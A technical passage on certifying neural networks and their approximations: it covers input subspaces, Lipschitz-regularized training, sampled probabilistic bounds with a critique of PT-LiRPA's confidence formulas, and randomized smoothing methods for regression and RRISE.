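Often only a few aspects of the input can change. If the possible inputs are x0 + Au, where u has k entries and the columns of A are orthonormal, then f(x0 + Au) is a network in u with first-layer weights W1A. All the methods for computing constants apply to this smaller network.

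In the small network, suppose the input can move only along (1, −1). At distance u from the centre, the output is 2 tanh(u/√2), whose curvature constant is 0.770 instead of 6.93. The radius of the linear stand-in rises from 0.170 to 0.510. Along (1, 1), both f and the stand-in are always zero, so every radius is valid.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses a contest benchmark of this type. The benchmark describes smooth brightness changes across a CIFAR-10 image with 16 parameters instead of 3,072 independent pixel values. An extra layer in front of the classifier turns the parameters into an image. The combined network has about 45,000 units, and α,β-CROWN settled 70 of the 72 cases within five minutes each. Sixteen dimensions are still too many for simple splitting, since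 halving every side of a box creates 65,536 pieces.

Such a certificate covers brightness changes but not noise in individual pixels. The program that uses the stand-in has to check that a new input lies along the chosen directions. If the input is a distance t away from them, the error can grow by another (L_f + L_g)t. In the small network, an input 0.01 off the line can add 0.037 to the error, more than a third of the tolerance.

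### Training for small constants

Anyone who can retrain the network can add its bound to the training loss. Singla and Feizi did this in 2020 with their curvature bound. They penalized the proved bound rather than an estimate of the curvature because a bound far above the true value makes the certificate vacuous. On MNIST, 69.8% of test images were both correctly classified and certified with two-layer networks, 57.8% with three layers and 53.2% with four. Networks trained with interval bounds reached about 45% at each depth. Singla and Feizi also found a condition under which their certified distance to the nearest label change is exact. It held for 44% of images with two layers but only 20% with four. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* instead penalizes a Lipschitz bound, for regression networks with one hidden layer.

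A penalty can remove slack without changing the function. Suppose one linear layer multiplies x₁ by 10, another multiplies it by 0.1, and both leave x₂ unchanged. Together they return their input, so L = 1, but the product of their norms is 10. Training can lower this product to 1 without reducing accuracy. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* proves that, for square linear layers that together return their input, the product equals L only when no layer stretches one direction more than another. Minimizing the product leads to such layers.

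The paper's training method minimizes

loss + μ · (product of norms),

and regularly multiplies μ by the current product divided by the target. The penalty thus grows while the bound is too high and shrinks once it is low enough. The method also replaces each activation with the pair cos x and sin x. The squares of their slopes always add up to 1, so a layer can never go flat and leave the product far above the true constant, as in the example with two ReLUs.

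On MNIST, the researchers compared this method with several others at ten target constants between 10 and 100, and it had the lowest training loss at seven. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target, so lowering the constant tenfold reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Even with L = 10, though, a constant stand-in with δ = 0.1 has a radius of only 0.01, which allows six pixels to change by one grey level each.

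Some tasks limit how small the constant L can be. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. If the reconstruction is exact, the output moves as far as the input, so Δ = d and L cannot be below 1. Autoencoders trained with the new method and a limit of L = 1 had 12–24% less training error than principal component analysis, the standard linear method. Existing ways of enforcing the limit did no better than principal component analysis, or barely better. Distances in these experiments use a norm chosen during training, so a radius needs converting before it applies to ordinary pixel distances.

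Accuracy falls more on harder tasks. Brau and colleagues describe a temperature setting in the training loss. Raising it certifies more images at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy. More training data helps slowly. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training set adds about 5% to the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified, and artificially generated images have added up to 8%. The drop in accuracy was much greater for language models, where the transformer with a bound of 10 had an accuracy of 21.2%.

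The restriction on L doesn't always limit what a network can represent. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks with skip connections and L = 1 can approximate any single-output function with L = 1 on a bounded region. If such a network loses accuracy, either the task needs a steeper function or training failed to find a good one. Brau and colleagues know of no such proof for functions with several outputs.

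Retraining also changes f, so the certificate covers only the new network and doesn't help someone who must approximate a model already in use.

### Bounds that hold with a stated confidence

Another option is to keep the network and accept a small chance that the certificate is wrong. Marzari and colleagues' method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random inputs from the region and records the range of each hidden value. CROWN then draws its straight lines using these ranges instead of guaranteed ones.

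A worked example in the paper has two inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLUs. The region is a box with half-width 2.

| Method | Output range |
|---|---|
| exact | −33 to 18.9 |
| intervals | −56 to 32 |
| CROWN | −42 to 24.3 |
| CROWN with sampled ranges | −34.4 to 24.2 |
| CROWN with sampled ranges plus a safety margin | −34.9 to 24.3 |

On image classifiers, the method certified larger ℓ∞ radii within which the label stays the same, averaged over ten images per network. For a five-layer CIFAR-10 network, the mean radius rose from 0.0024 with CROWN to 0.0087. The gain over newer verifiers on an MNIST network was smaller, but the mean radius was still at least 1.5 times as large. Computing the ranges from 350,000 samples took less than half a second per network. In a contest benchmark with 24 cases, α,β-CROWN left six undecided, and the sampled version classified all six as safe.

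Sampled ranges are always either exactly right or too narrow, so their reliability depends on the confidence calculation. The paper offers two such calculations. One covers only a fraction R of random inputs, and the confidence that the range from n samples contains this fraction is 1 − Rⁿ. For R = 0.999, 4,603 samples would give 99% confidence.

That formula is correct for one end of a range but not for both. With a single sample, the range is one point and covers practically nothing, yet the formula gives a positive confidence. For both ends, the confidence is

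1 − Rⁿ⁻¹(n(1 − R) + R),

which is 94.4% for 4,603 samples. Reaching 99% takes about 6,640. Even then, the remaining 0.1% of inputs can violate the bound by any amount, and an adversary can look for them.

The other calculation aims to cover every input by adding a safety margin to each range. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two lowest sampled values, the lower end moves down by

(Y₂ − Y₁)/((1 − p)⁻ᵃ − 1),

where p is the allowed probability of error. The number a describes how rare values near the minimum are: the share of inputs with values within t of the minimum is proportional to tᵃ. This is an assumption from extreme value theory, and the method estimates a from the samples.

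The printed margin is too small whenever a is above 1, because the exponent should be −1/a. Under the stated assumption, the printed margin reaches the true minimum with probability (1 − p)^(a²), not 1 − p. For p = 0.01, that probability is 96% when a = 2 and 37% when a = 10. If a value changes steadily across a box and has its minimum at a corner, a equals the number of inputs, so the problem gets worse with more inputs.

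The allowed error must also be shared among all m hidden units, which gives an overall confidence of 1 − 2mp. With 1,000 units, 99% confidence requires p ≤ 0.000005. The paper's measurements of the margin used p = 0.01, which makes 1 − 2mp negative in any network with more than 50 units. The paper reports an overall confidence of at least 99% for its comparison of radii, but the faulty exponent affects that figure too. The radii are best treated as estimates until someone corrects the calculation.

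In the small example, applying samples and margins directly to the output gave an upper limit of 18.83, below the true maximum of 132/7 ≈ 18.86. CROWN's lines were loose enough to cover the difference.

Without the assumption about a, the number of samples becomes impractically large. Proving that an estimate is within t of the minimum of a function with Lipschitz constant L requires a sample within t/L of the lowest point. By Marzari and colleagues' bound, the number of samples this takes grows exponentially with the dimension, much like the number of balls in a covering.

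### Certifying an average instead of the network

Randomized smoothing replaces f with its average over random noise:

f_σ(x) = average of f(x + e),

where each entry of e is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The average changes slowly even if f doesn't, because the noise around two nearby inputs mostly covers the same points. Brau and colleagues give a result for functions with values between 0 and 1 that implies a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.399/σ for the average, whatever f is. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, a constant stand-in for f_σ has a radius of 0.125. This holds even for a transformer whose own bound is 10²⁶⁴, provided that its output lies in this range.

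Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, derive larger radii for networks that predict a number, using measurements of f near the centre. Let C be the variance of f(x0 + e). Moving the centre by s changes the probability of each noisy input by a known ratio, and the variance of that ratio is exp(‖s‖²/σ²) − 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, then gives

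|f_σ(x0 + s) − f_σ(x0)| ≤ √C · √(exp(‖s‖²/σ²) − 1).

Setting the right side equal to δ gives r = σ√(ln(1 + δ²/C)).

Knowing the length G of the gradient of f_σ at x0 tightens the bound at distance ρ to

Gρ + √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(ρ²/σ²) − 1 − ρ²/σ²).

For the function x₁ − x₂ with σ = 0.1, C is 0.02 and G is √2. For δ = 0.1, the variance alone gives a radius of 0.064. With the gradient, the second term vanishes and the radius is 0.0707, which is exact.

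Zhang and Frank tested the method on a network that estimates the rotation angle of a handwritten digit, with a tolerance of 10°. Using the gradient and the limits on the output, they certified a mean Euclidean radius of 0.210 over 100 images, compared with 0.090 without the gradient and 0.120 for an earlier smoothing method. They also used an attack to search for violations at σ = 0.5. For 82 images, the distance at which the attack succeeded averaged 3.4 times the certified radius. An attack can only overestimate the true radius, so the true radius for these images is on average at most about 3.4 times the certified one. For the other 18 images, the attack found no violation up to a distance of 5.

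For two of the 82 images, however, the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, once at 0.39 times that radius. C and G are estimated from random samples, and their confidence intervals are exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. Zhang and Frank attribute the two failures to sampling error and note that 95% intervals allow for some failures.

The certificate covers f_σ, not f. Suppose f has one input, equals 5 within 0.01 of some point and is zero everywhere else. With σ = 0.5, the average f_σ never exceeds 0.08. A constant can therefore approximate f_σ to within δ = 0.1 at every distance, but it is off by almost 5 from f at the spike. If f has a Lipschitz constant L and k inputs, f and f_σ differ by at most Lσ√k, but this bound is useful only if L is small, and the lack of a small L was the original problem.

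More noise usually makes the average flatter and moves it further from f. In a second test, the method certified a mean radius of 2.15, with a tolerance of six years, for a network that estimates a person's age from a photo. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.75, three quarters of the range from black to white. A large radius is useless if the average has lost the information in the image, so users should also check the accuracy of f_σ.

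*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that sampling takes up to 100,000 runs of f per input for a high-confidence label certificate. A stored average needs these runs only once per centre. But if the alternative is a single run of f for each new input, storing the average saves computation only after about 100,000 inputs have fallen in the same ball.

RRISE trains a second network to predict the result of the sampling in one pass. The predicted probabilities can be too high, so Park and colleagues compare them with sampled results on held-out images and subtract a fixed allowance. If the predicted probability of the top class is 0.95, the allowance is 0.05 and σ = 0.5, the certified radius falls from 0.82 to 0.64. The share of images both correctly classified and certified stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling, and the savings from avoiding sampling offset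 the training after roughly 100,000 inputs.

The confidence stated in RRISE applies to new inputs drawn at random from the same source as the held-out images. Like the error budgets of caches, it isn't a guarantee for each individual input, and it doesn't apply when an adversary chooses the inputs. The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier's label, not its scores.
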